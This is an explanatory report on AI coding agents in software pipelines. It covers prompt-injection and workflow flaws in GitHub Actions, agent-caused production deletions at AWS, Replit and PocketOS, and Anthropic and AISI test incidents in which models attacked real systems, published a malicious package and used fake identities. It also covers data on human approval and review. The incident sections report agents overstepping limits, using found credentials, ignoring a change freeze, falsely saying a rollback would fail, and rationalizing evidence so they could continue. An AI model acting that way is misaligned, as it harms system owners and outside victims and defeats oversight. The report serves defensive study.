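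Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the credential thefts, because the agent could no longer run the commands that find a token. But an attacker can still manipulate a review, even if the agent can only comment, because the attack only requires the agent to read the flawed code and leave the flaw out of its comment.

For the same reason, taking away the agent's power to merge doesn't help much. A person then makes the final decision, but possibly after reading a review that describes the code as safe. All the attacks in that row count as successes because the researchers kept their original test, which was whether the review omitted the flaw or whether the credential leaked. The defense does prevent merges that no person has approved.

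The zero for trusted authors is less impressive than it looks, because every attack in the suite came from someone outside the trusted list and the filter refuses to review outsiders' work. A malicious configuration file that someone had already merged would still take effect. The shop could meet the problem only in this way, for example if a developer copied a project template with a malicious CLAUDE.md into the private repository. The agent would then load that file when working for a trusted colleague.

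Removing Markdown files also hides genuine documentation from the reviewer, and it may not block every route of attack. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these routes, but they point out that vendors keep adding new kinds of configuration, so a maintainer's list of files to block will fall behind.

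Vendors are better placed to maintain such a list, and two of them have begun. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), a stranger's pull request could once include a settings file that made Anthropic's action start a program the attacker chose. Since version 1.0.74, the action has replaced that file and the folder of Claude settings with the versions from the pull request's target branch. CLAUDE.md is not among the files OSV lists, so maintainers shouldn't assume the fix covers it.

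Google's change to folder trust in Gemini CLI is broader but easier to undo, because a maintainer only has to mark the folder as trusted. In the OSV entry, Google advises maintainers whose workflow handles strangers' input to harden it and then mark the folder as trusted, so their protection depends entirely on how well they harden the workflow.

### Two ways for an issue to take control

GitInject shows what can happen in five workflows. Wang and colleagues studied how common such vulnerabilities are by looking for two kinds of flaw. Both appear in the workflow that labels new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository, apparently the one Worty and Madder used to get in.

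The workflow has two jobs. The first gives Codex the title and text of a new issue and asks for a list of suitable labels. The second takes the list and runs a command that applies the labels. By default, only people with write access can start the action, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. The maintainers had opened it to everyone, presumably so that it would also label issues from the public.

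In a *prompt-to-agent* flaw, a stranger's text reaches an agent that can take actions. For example, the text of an issue might cause Codex to do something other than choose labels, using whatever tools and permissions the first job gives it.

In a *prompt-to-script* flaw, the stranger's text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script then acts on that answer. The model needs no tools. In the labeling example, the second job uses the list it receives without checking it, so a stranger could choose the labels.

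The same pattern can do much more harm than a wrong label. GitHub's official collection of starter workflows included one that asked a model to summarize each new issue and then pasted the summary into a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could close the quoted text early, and the runner would execute the rest as commands. A stranger who could influence the summary could therefore run code on the runner.

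### How the scan follows a stranger's text

Wang and colleagues wrote a program called TaintAWI to find these flaws. It reads workflow files without running them and uses taint analysis, an established technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program.

1. TaintAWI marks the fields that a stranger can fill in, such as an issue's title, a comment or a branch name.
2. It follows each marked value as the workflow copies it into variables, scripts and later jobs.
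3. If a marked value reaches the prompt of an agent that can act, TaintAWI records a prompt-to-agent flaw.
4. If a marked value reaches any model's prompt, TaintAWI also marks the model's answer. It records a prompt-to-script flaw if that answer reaches a command that can change something.
5. It discards any path that a stranger can't start, for example because the action accepts only people with write access. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore malicious instructions doesn't count as protection.

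The program found a path from a stranger's text to a model or script in 881 workflows and discarded 362 that had effective access checks. The researchers read the remaining 519 and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows they scanned.

"Exploitable" here means the route is open and a stranger can start the workflow. Nobody carried out the attacks. The fourth step assumes that a model will pass on the attacker's influence, but six of the nine models in the GitInject study refused every malicious request in a pull request or issue except the billing attack. A workflow file also can't show whether the project's other settings would block an attack, or whether the secrets it names still exist.

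The scan also misses real flaws. Wang and colleagues checked 400 warnings that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real flaws among them. More importantly, the method doesn't cover some of the attacks described earlier. TaintAWI starts from the text fields of issues, pull requests and the like, so it would apparently miss a malicious CLAUDE.md. It also assumes that an action's access check works. Until January 2026, a workflow that used Anthropic's action in agent mode would have passed the scan, even though RyotaK had found that any GitHub App could get around the check.

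One of the study's recommendations has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only an issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps text written by a stranger out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads it. RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's triage workflow worked after Claude fetched the issue this way.

### Most of the flaws did not involve an agent

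Of the 496 flaws, 393 were in workflows that use ai-inference, a GitHub component that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer but can't run commands or edit files. Only 103 flaws were prompt-to-agent, equal to 0.8% of the workflows scanned. Most of the 496 therefore involve scripts that use a model's answer without enough checking.

Dividing the flaws by the number of workflows that use each component gives a striking pattern.

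| Component | Workflows using it | Exploitable flaws | Share | Built-in check on who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's claude-code-base-action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The components with a built-in check have far lower rates. Some of the difference must have other causes, such as the copying of faulty examples. But most of the effective checks come from vendors' defaults, because maintainers rarely add their own. Of the 881 workflows with a risky path, 335 had an effective check from the component, and only 56 had one in the workflow file.

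Only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions offer such a check, but they include the two most popular coding agents, which appear in about 5,700 of the 13,392 workflows. The rarity of the check therefore matters less than it might seem, and it matters most to someone choosing a less familiar action.

The numbers of workflows are already out of date. In a May 2026 study, Wang and colleagues found 5,212 workflow files that used Anthropic's main action, and Isbarov and colleagues counted about 30,300 in September. Use has surely grown, but not necessarily sixfold, because GitHub's code search cuts off long lists of results and the two groups may have handled this differently. Neither count includes private repositories, where companies keep most of their code.

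Wang and colleagues also ran four other security scanners, including GitHub's CodeQL, and none found more than 78 of the 496 flaws. These scanners generally stop tracing untrusted text once it reaches a prompt, so they don't follow what happens to the model's answer. The comparison favors TaintAWI, since the 496 are all flaws that TaintAWI had found. Still, a clean result from an ordinary scanner doesn't prove that a workflow with a model in it is safe.

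### Reporting the flaws to maintainers

Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 flaws, but the projects had not fixed them. The other 343 were new. Wang and colleagues gave priority to 187 of these, in repositories that had at least one star (a user's bookmark) or one recorded successful workflow run. The remaining 156 were apparently in repositories that had neither, so many of the 496 flaws may pose little danger.

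In 102 of the 187 cases, the project had no private channel for security reports, so the researchers could only ask the maintainers to set one up. They sent full reports for the other 85 and had received 26 responses by the time they published. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the flaws, including one in nnU-Net, a widely used tool for analyzing medical images. OpenAI and Google had acknowledged the other two.

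Google's flaw was in an example workflow that asks Gemini to label a batch of issues. The script checked that the labels were valid but not that the issue numbers belonged to the batch, so one malicious issue could change the labels on another. Google corrected the example after the report, but more than 100 other workflows had already adopted the original or a close variant.

GitHub's summary template had a similar problem. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but projects that had copied the earlier version kept the flaw. Wang and colleagues found 93 of these copies and had to report the problem to the affected projects separately.

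## Production damage by agents with no attacker involved

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

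Amazon blames an engineer's permissions. If permissions fully explain such accidents, companies can protect themselves by applying their existing access rules for staff to agents. But those rules may be too loose if agents make mistakes that staff rarely make.

### How Kiro interrupted an AWS service

The newspaper's account of what Kiro did comes from four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a reply the next day disputing the cause but not the main events. Amazon said that the affected service was AWS Cost Explorer, that the interruption was limited to one of its 39 geographic regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" but did not say how long it lasted, and it did not deny that Kiro had deleted something.

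According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineer in this case had a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) that allowed more access than Amazon expected. Engineers normally need a second person's approval for such a change, but these engineers went ahead without it.

Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. The broad role made the deletion possible, but presumably someone also either approved it or had turned the requests off. Amazon has not said which. Kiro is a coding assistant that engineers usually run themselves, so this may not have been a background agent in the strict sense. But a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which is just as risky as running a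 background agent.

Employees also described a second disruption, involving an older Amazon assistant called Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that both cases were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon went further, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if the second disruption affected only an internal system.

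After the December outage, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If it does not, an engineer could get a colleague's approval for access and then hand the work to an agent, and the colleague would never see the command that deletes the environment.

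Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, had outages soon afterwards. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a March briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI, without fully established safeguards, among the contributing factors. CNBC reported that someone had removed the reference to AI from the note before engineers met to discuss it. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that one was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far.

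Amazon's position is consistent, but the sign-off rule doesn't quite fit it. If AI tools don't change the risk, there is little reason to review AI-assisted changes more strictly than others. The rule may be a precaution while the company learns how often these tools fail.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had a similar accident while building an app with Replit, a service whose agent builds and hosts software from a chat. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that wiped the app's production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

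Lemkin was giving the agent instructions interactively as it worked. The agent already had the app's ordinary access to the database, so it did not need to find a credential, and Replit did not yet automatically separate development and live data. Lemkin's freeze on changes existed only as text in the chat. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the two databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

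On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted a storage volume that held the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when a credential did not match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found a forgotten one in an unrelated file.

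Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. The backups that customers could see disappeared too, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories and confirmation emails.

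Abdelwahab agrees with most of this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request to Railway's API (its interface for other software) deleted the volume immediately. Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. It recovered the database, which Crane confirmed on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The API now has the same 48-hour delay as the website.

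Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens limited to one project or one environment. Abdelwahab admits that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. Even a narrower token might not have saved the database. A token for managing the live site's domains has to work in the production environment, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention any way to stop a project token from deleting volumes there.

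Cursor's agent was running on a developer's own computer, not as a hosted background agent, although it is unclear from either account whether anyone was watching. A hosted agent with default settings would have had more trouble causing the same damage. Copilot cloud agent, for instance, starts on a fresh machine without the developer's personal files, and its firewall would probably have blocked Railway's API because it is not a package registry. But an administrator who wanted the agent to manage test servers might well have given it the token and allowed the API's address through the firewall.

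### Attacks on real systems during tests

Two sets of security tests in 2026 provide better evidence about how agents misjudge their surroundings, because the testers published detailed analyses and reran the situations. The models were told to break into something, unlike a coding agent asked to add gift cards to a shop, and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that vendors put on their public products.

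Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first cases in July. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organizations.

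Claude Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. In the exercise, it found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

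In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. An internal research model broke into a third organization but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

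In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's disposition to act as people intend). Much like Amazon, it reasoned that someone had set up the environment wrongly and that Claude had acted reasonably on the false information it received.

Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in its September assessment. The interpretation had relied too heavily on the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it acts, where Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. To test this explanation, the researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

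The researchers also showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies, which did not have the preceding hours of work in their context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic therefore attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in completing its task.

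This is strong evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 was simply misinformed. It is less clear how far the finding extends to other models, since Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

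### The attempt to get malicious code merged

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

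In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept the pull request. The maintainer refused, so human review stopped the code before it was merged. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, and the prompt did not forbid other uses. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within its limits. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the disabled safeguards. AISI accepts that its choices contributed but says some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

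In October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), used simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

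The second result matters more to someone running a coding agent. If an owner tests an agent by asking whether it is acceptable to delete a live database to fix a failing test, the agent may answer correctly and still delete the database halfway through a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise treats the model's actions as evidence about its alignment as well as about AISI's test setup.

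### Could a person have made the same mistakes?

Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same outage with any developer tool, or with a person typing the commands. Amazon is right, at least about permissions. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment, and a developer with the PocketOS token could have deleted the volume. Railway's API handled the agent's request the same way it would have handled one from a deployment script.

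The support thread *Postgress volume lost* provides some direct evidence for this view. In it, another Railway customer asked for help after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes permanently and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the website. This gap endangered anyone who used the API, whether or not an agent sent that request. When Railway (2026) announced the repair, it said the delay would guard against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

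But Amazon's argument explains only why the deletion was possible, not why anyone would choose to delete a working environment to fix a problem in it. To show that agents are no worse than engineers, Amazon would need to compare how often each makes such a choice with the same access. It told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. All sides also have an interest in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway wants customers to use its own agent tools, and Crane had contacted lawyers when blaming Railway and Cursor.

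The nine seconds at PocketOS probably overstate the importance of speed, the difference between agents and people that is mentioned most often. A person could have sent the same request just as quickly, but the agent was faster at everything before it, such as searching the files for a token and working out how to use it. A developer would have taken longer over those steps and might have asked a colleague about the mismatched credential in the meantime. Kiro's 13 hours measure how long the service was unavailable, not how quickly the agent worked.

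The agents' persistence in finishing a task seems more important. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the conduct in the AISI tests "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants wishes in ways its owner never wanted. The term also fits the PocketOS case, where nobody had asked for a deletion or made one impossible. The agent treated a token it happened to find in an unrelated file as one it was entitled to use. Most employees would at least have wondered whose it was. Mythos 5 went much further. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it looked for money to pay for the phone number it needed to get one, before finding an email provider that did not require a phone number.

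Engineers have also long confused test systems with live ones, and companies separate the two partly for that reason. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An engineer might easily have made the same guess. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it made the mistake, because a model can produce a plausible account without a reliable record of what happened.

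A more unusual problem arises when evidence starts to contradict the agent's guess. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. That is one hosting company's impression, but Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 support it. People rationalize too, but an engineer who spent a day breaking into what looked increasingly like an unrelated company would probably ask someone. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the agent had nobody to ask.

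Amazon is right about the remedy but too quick to dismiss the agent's part in the accident. Many companies give engineers more access than they need and rely on them not to use it. An agent may use all of that access, so permissions that have caused no trouble with careful staff may not be safe to give an agent.

### What would have stopped each event

The table lists measures that do not depend on whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

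| Event | Narrower access | A check or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | A role that could not delete the environment | A second person's approval of the deletion itself |
| Replit deletion | A development database separate from the live one | A freeze that the database enforced |
| PocketOS deletion | A token that could manage domains but not volumes | A 48-hour delay before deletion became permanent |
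| Anthropic's tests | No internet connection | Automatic blocking of dangerous actions |
| AISI's test | Access only to the sites and types of request needed for tools | The maintainer's review, which worked |

Narrower access would have been the most dependable protection in nearly every case, because it does not require anyone to notice the mistake. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI's test would have been harder to restrict. Agents often download tools from GitHub, and Mythos 5 also submitted its malicious code there. A list of permitted sites would therefore have had to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking posts to it.

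Written instructions were much less reliable. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to stop making changes, and PocketOS's project had rules against destructive commands. Clear limits are still worth writing down. In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise, and Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorization supports this. But an agent that overlooks a rule or explains it away can still do whatever its credentials allow.

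Automatic checks performed better but did not prevent everything. Anthropic tested the classifiers that review actions in Claude Code's auto mode against its three main incidents and found that they would have stopped two. Railway recommends that agents use its predefined tools instead of the raw API. This limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong system, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

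Delaying deletion works well for stored data, since the owner can cancel a deletion that nobody intended. A delay would not have prevented an outage for AWS customers if Kiro had taken the live service down at once, and it does not help after software has reached other people's machines. PyPI removed Claude's package within about an hour but could not undo what the package had done on the 15 systems that ran it.

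## What people can see when an agent works unattended

Requiring a second person's approval might have stopped Kiro from deleting a live environment, and a maintainer's review kept Mythos 5's malicious code out of a real project. Both checks depend on someone seeing an action or its result before it takes effect. How much that person can see depends on how much freedom the agent has.

### Four levels of autonomy

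At the lowest level, an assistant only suggests code. If a developer at the ceramics shop writes the gift-card feature this way, the suggestions appear in the editor and do nothing until the developer accepts them. The repository normally records accepted lines as the developer's own work, so a colleague can't tell which lines came from a model.

At the next level, the agent can run commands, but the developer approves each one. The developer sees the command but not necessarily its effects. A request to run the tests looks harmless, but its effects depend on test files the agent may have rewritten a minute earlier. The session leaves a transcript, and any outside service the agent contacts logs the requests under the developer's credentials.

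A background agent works at the third level, where the run ends in a pull request. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The engineer could read every changed line before merging, but a pull request does not show which sites the agent contacted or which keys it used during those seven hours. Only the session log might show that, and by the time someone reads it, the actions have already taken effect.

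The pipeline may also have run many workflows before a reviewer looks at the pull request. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,067 agent pull requests that triggered 61,837 workflow runs, about 20 per pull request.

At the fourth level, an event starts the agent, which can run without anyone knowing. If the shop's nightly agent could merge its own fixes, the deployment workflow would release them, and the developers might first see a change on the live site. The commit and workflow logs would only help them work out afterwards what had happened.

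Agents that can merge or deploy code are probably uncommon in public projects. For *GHAgentCI* (2026), Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues searched about 197,000 active GitHub repositories and found that 6,345 had used an agent in a workflow at some point. Judging by the workflow files, 38.4% of the current agent workflows mainly review code, 34.4% sort issues, and only 5.7% write code. The study does not count how many can merge or deploy code.

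An owner may struggle even to list these agents, because their files look much like ordinary workflows. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.1% of new agent workflows used a vendor's ready-made action, down from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025. A search for the names of those actions would miss more than half of that quarter's new workflows. Among workflows that start from an issue or a comment, 19% state their token's permissions. For the rest, a colleague reading the file would have to check the repository's settings to learn what the agent may change.

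### How supervision changes with experience

The best data on how people use this freedom comes from a vendor, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on its models.

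For Claude Code, Anthropic measured three things:

- **Automatic approval.** People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.
- **Interruptions.** New users stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.
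- **Length of runs.** The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled.

Interruptions rose as people grew used to the tool. If people had simply stopped supervising, both approvals and interruptions should have become rarer. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since a user who approves every command can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt.

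The rise in interruptions is limited evidence of safety. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Such interruptions show that someone was paying attention, but not that they would have recognized a dangerous command. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

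The comparison by experience has another weakness. It covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

The larger problem for background agents is that people can interrupt an agent only if they are present. The Claude Code figures come from sessions with a user at the keyboard. The data on customers' agents give a rough idea of what happens elsewhere. In those data, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude also judged whether a person was involved, and it sometimes detected one where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

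Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These questions help a developer who is watching, but an agent that asks one overnight either waits until morning or continues without an answer.

### What people notice when they approve commands

Users reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests, and an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests this is partly because many people don't read them. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

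The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

The automatic classifier that now reviews Claude Code's actions blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both. Requiring a person's approval in addition to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

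The testers had little at stake because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. An engineer connected to a live database might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default in its own product, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Many users had already turned off most requests for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. But when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them surely just wanted a different feature, but the rejection rate still suggests that people think more carefully when they are occasionally asked about the work as a whole than when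 they are asked for the fiftieth time to approve a command.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

People usually judge a background agent's work when they review its pull request. Most research on these reviews uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents. Its most-used subset contains 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that the data does not separate agents that worked autonomously from those a developer was directing. The reviews also date from 2025, so they involve older agents.

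*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no review for 61.4% of these pull requests. Of those that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI. Together, these figures imply that a person reviewed about 16% of the total.

That looks alarming until one compares agents with people in the same projects. The shares below follow from the study's counts.

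| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People were almost as likely to review agents' work as other people's. About 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's work. The remaining comments include brief approvals, thanks and criticism, so the study can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

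Other ways of counting give very different results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent pull requests that projects with at least 500 stars had merged or rejected. Only 1,249, or 11%, had no human comment. This sample was limited to more popular projects and finished pull requests, and a comment is not necessarily a review.

The situation has probably improved since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public projects over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to nearly 14%, the usual figure for people's pull requests.

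For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. For pull requests that people wrote themselves, the author was the only person who examined the work in 21.5% of cases. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. GitHub takes the stricter view for Copilot cloud agent and does not let its user approve the resulting pull request.

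### Whether reviewers become less careful

A project may review more of its agents' work while each reviewer looks less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. The sample was 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

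The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose from 27.9% to 42.4% between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's work, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a rise of 6.1 percentage points. One of Yu and colleagues' averages is identical, so the two studies probably share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

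Greater trust in the agents remains a serious alternative explanation. All the main agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The pull requests did not get smaller, so size does not explain the change, but the study did not measure code quality. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

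Yu and colleagues also found that approval of people's pull requests fell over the same months, which suggests that reviewers had not simply become more lenient. That comparison may be unreliable because the 6,618 pull requests it treats as human work apparently include 1,044 made by bots or agents. Duma and colleagues found and removed that many from the pull requests labeled as human work in AIDev, leaving 5,574, and the two numbers add up to exactly 6,618.

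### Changes to the pipeline's own files

Review matters most when an agent edits a workflow, since the edit can change what runs with the project's secrets. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) found that such edits are rare, with pipeline files accounting for 1.1% of agents' file changes (7,817 of 711,923).

Projects merged 67.8% of the 2,383 pull requests that changed pipeline files and 71.8% of the 31,197 that did not. Reviewers were therefore only slightly less likely to accept pipeline changes, and for some agents they were more likely to. For example, they merged 58.7% of Copilot's pipeline changes and 40.9% of its other pull requests.

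Merge rates are a poor measure of security review. According to earlier research summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most pull requests are rejected because reviewers abandon them, they duplicate other work, or their builds or tests fail.

Ghaleb also found that workflow runs succeeded about equally often whether or not the agent had changed the pipeline (75.6% and 74.9%), and concluded that these changes are as reliable as ordinary code. This is good evidence that agents write workflows that run, but not that the workflows are secure, since a workflow that lets strangers steal a credential can still finish every run successfully.

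### The Snowflake flaw

The data company Snowflake had a workflow of this kind in the public repository for its .NET connector, which lets other programs use its service. The workflow ran whenever someone opened an issue, and it held a credential for Jira, where Snowflake tracks its internal work.

Until June 18, 2026, the workflow safely handled an issue's title as data. That day, Snowflake merged a pull request that made the workflow paste the title directly into a shell command, so anyone with a GitHub account could run commands on the runner by putting them in an issue title. A condition that seemed to restrict who could start the workflow let everyone through because it checked a value that does not exist for issues.

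Five days later, Red Agent, an AI tool made by the security company Wiz, found the flaw. Wiz (2026) reports that the tool's first attack failed with a syntax error, and that it then corrected the mistake and obtained the Jira credential. The credential gave read access to projects on engineering, security compliance and bug bounties. Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and replaced the credential the next day.

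Wiz sells security products, and its article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Wiz says the tool worked without human intervention but sometimes uses "we" when describing the same steps, so outsiders can't easily judge how much people helped.

Wiz first claimed that Copilot Autofix, GitHub's tool for repairing security flaws, had written the vulnerable code. The commit on the main branch listed Autofix as a co-author. But The Hacker News examined the original commits and found that Autofix had changed a different file. The unsafe lines were in an August 2025 commit under a Snowflake engineer's name.

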